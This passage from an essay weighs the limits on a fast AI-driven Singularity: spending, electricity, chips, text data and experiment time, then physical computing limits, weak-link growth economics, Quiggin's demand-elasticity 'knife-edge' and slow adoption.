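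How much sooner depends on what customers will pay. DSHR's Blog ridicules SpaceX's forecast of $28.5 trillion in potential markets, including $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI. If revenue came anywhere near that, investors could pay for several more years of growth, but if it fell far short, they would stop investing long before the money ran out.

### Electricity and chips

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Doubling in five years means growth of 15% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year. At these rates, data centres' total computing would grow by about 60% a year. The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year.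 Companies can devote a larger share of their electricity to AI, but only until AI uses all of it.

Getting power to the right place is a bigger problem than a worldwide shortage of energy. In 2025 the agency noted that a company can build a data centre in two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. But in a 2025 study with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor supplies.

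An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2024, estimated that the power available in 2030 would support a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. Chip supply would allow a run four or five times larger, limited mainly by shortages of advanced packaging and fast memory. If the largest runs have grown four- or fivefold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and keep growing at that rate, they will reach the power limit roughly between late 2028 and late 2029, and the chip limit about a year later.

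More chips don't always help, either. Genewein and colleagues point out that large systems can spend much of their time moving data between chips and memory, which wastes some of the extra computing power.

### Text and experiments

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that models would have used all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate more text, but training them repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, avoided this problem when it learned by playing against itself, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Work in programming and mathematics can also be checked automatically, so the shortage will matter most in subjects where only people can judge the work.

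A commenter on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper pointed out that such limits are not independent. A company that lacks data can spend more on computing to generate it, or look for algorithms that need less of it. This makes any single shortage less serious, but it doesn't help much if computing, power and money run short together.

Experiments take time even when everything else is plentiful. Kelly objects to the Singularity on these grounds in *Thinkism*, arguing that people who expect it place too much faith in thinking alone. Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They calculate that a company could, within hours, match the eighteenfold increase in researchers behind Moore's law by switching computing power from other work to AI researchers. But those researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of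 better chips without limit.

Experiment time limits the speed of progress more than its final height. If a project takes one month of thinking and two months of training a model, infinitely fast thinkers would shorten it only from three months to two, though they could also run more experiments at once and choose them better.

| Limit | When it would bind at recent growth rates | Main ways round it |
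|---|---|---|
| Spending | About 2028–2031 | More revenue from AI |
| Electricity | Already in some places; about 2029 for the largest training runs | On-site power, more efficient chips |
| Chips | About 2030 | New factories, better use of existing chips |
| Human-written text | 2026–2032 | Simulations, generated data, practice on checkable problems |
| Experiment time | Once AI does most of the thinking | Parallel and better-chosen experiments |

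Most of these dates fall around the end of the decade, so the present growth in computing is unlikely to last far into the 2030s. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that AI will keep its pace until at least 2030, and equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. They expect frictions to turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before it reaches infinity, but say the point at which this will happen is unknown. The dates in the table don't remove that uncertainty because they concern inputs, and AI could pass human ability before the inputs slow down, or afterwards through better algorithms.

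### How far away are the limits of physics?

Kurzweil's supporters reply that matter could support vastly more computing than any machine does today. A reader made this case in 2005 under *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by Quiggin, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd had calculated the most operations per second that a given amount of energy allows:

maximum operations per second = 2E/(πħ)

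Here E is the energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Converting one kilogram of matter into energy gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which sets a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A leading AI chip performs about 10¹⁶ simple operations per second. If it weighed one kilogram, it would need about 115 doublings to reach Lloyd's limit, which would take nearly two centuries at one doubling every 1.7 years.

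Nobody could use such a computer, since it would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. The heat released by computing sets a more practical limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which is called Landauer's limit. AI chips use very roughly 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, tens of millions of times more, although each operation involves many bits.

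Conventional silicon will stop improving long before it gets that close. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2023 that silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit by about 2039, six years before Kurzweil's date. His forecast would then depend on a successor to silicon, or on companies building far more power plants. A much more efficient successor is physically possible, but researchers may not find one in time.

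### Weak links

Even if AI goes far beyond human ability, the rest of the economy may not keep up. Suppose a consultant spends four hours analysing data for each report and four hours interviewing the client's staff. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the consultant can finish two reports a day instead of one. A cleverer AI won't make a third possible, because the interviews still take four hours each time. When half the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, output at most doubles. As with the bottlenecks in AI research, the limit rises to tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, so automating the last few tasks makes the most difference.

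Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Their basic formula can be written as:

output = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and a negative ρ means that a surplus of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose ρ is −1 and every Xᵢ starts at 1. If Xᵢ becomes infinite for half the tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, output rises from 1 to 2. If workers from the automated half then move to the other tasks and double the amount that gets done, output reaches 4, which is more than in the consultant's case but still finite.

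Some tasks may fail to improve because of physical limits rather than human ones. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. A plant that already turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity can't double its output from the same fuel, however intelligent its designer.

History gives the argument some support. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones, one of the three economists, on how much computers have improved. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk that included a more extreme example. Software makes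 up about 2% of American output, so on the weak-link formula an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate future economic growth in a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only because machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

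### What if machines do the remaining tasks too?

Believers expect machines to take over those last tasks much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the main limit on robots is ordinary hardware engineering, and that better software is starting to make up for it. The blogger expects the bottlenecks that remain after 2030 to be mostly things like energy rather than human labour, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. That is close to the 34% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. In the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario that the blogger discusses, growth is 13%.

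The economists' own results support part of this reply. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Most growth therefore came from automating more tasks, which turned weak links into strong ones. Tasks that machines can't do become scarce and expensive, so automating them is very profitable.

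The dispute also depends on how easily one task can replace another. Aghion and colleagues show that if tasks can substitute for one another somewhat more easily, with ρ at zero, output can reach infinity while people still do some of the work. Jones and Tonetti cite another economist's estimate, which suggests that substitution between machines and workers is harder than in that case. But the estimate comes from an economy in which machines couldn't reason or hold a conversation, so it may not hold for AI.

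*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of their disagreement to weak links. Both groups accept that automating everything would have enormous effects, but they disagree about how long the last tenth of the work will take, which is hard to predict from progress on the first nine-tenths. The argument is a good reason to expect the economy to change later than AI does, but gives little reason to think it won't change much.

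### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin first set out his argument about what happens as computing gets cheaper in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005). It depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1%.

If the price of computing halves and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. After ten halvings, spending has grown 32-fold in the first case and shrunk to 1/32 of its original level in the second.

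In the first case, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin's example was communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70% around 1990 as signals became digital. In the second case, computing becomes almost free and stops contributing to growth. Quiggin called steady growth a knife-edge because it requires an elasticity very close to one.

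The economy has nevertheless stayed near that edge for decades, with information technology's share roughly constant. This agrees with Nordhaus's finding that spending had not shifted towards goods whose prices fall fast. Quiggin suggested that many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement needs exponentially more computing. If so, people keep buying more computing as it gets cheaper but get only a little more benefit each time.

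In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applies his earlier argument to the tokens that AI companies sell. Demand is growing fast as tokens get cheaper, but he doubts it will grow fast enough to pay for the new data centres. He thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, investors would lose most of their money and the building boom would stop.

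But the elasticity may change as AI improves. People who have no use for a thousand mediocre answers might pay a lot for one machine that can run a factory. Past demand for computing is therefore a better guide to demand for more of the same AI than to demand for AI that can do new kinds of work.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products on them and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Their best example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years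 later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

Believers can answer that a capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help to reorganise the company that uses it, and could learn the company's existing software and procedures as a new employee does. The revenue of the leading AI companies suggests that customers are buying quickly, although a company can pay for AI long before it changes how it works. Some of the obstacles are laws, professional licensing and patients' distrust, and a cleverer machine may not remove those any faster.

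Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a sudden transformation of the world economy. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it. But those companies depend on outside customers for money. If hospitals, schools and factories take decades to adopt AI, its makers may be unable to keep raising their spending on computing, which would also slow the improvement of AI models.
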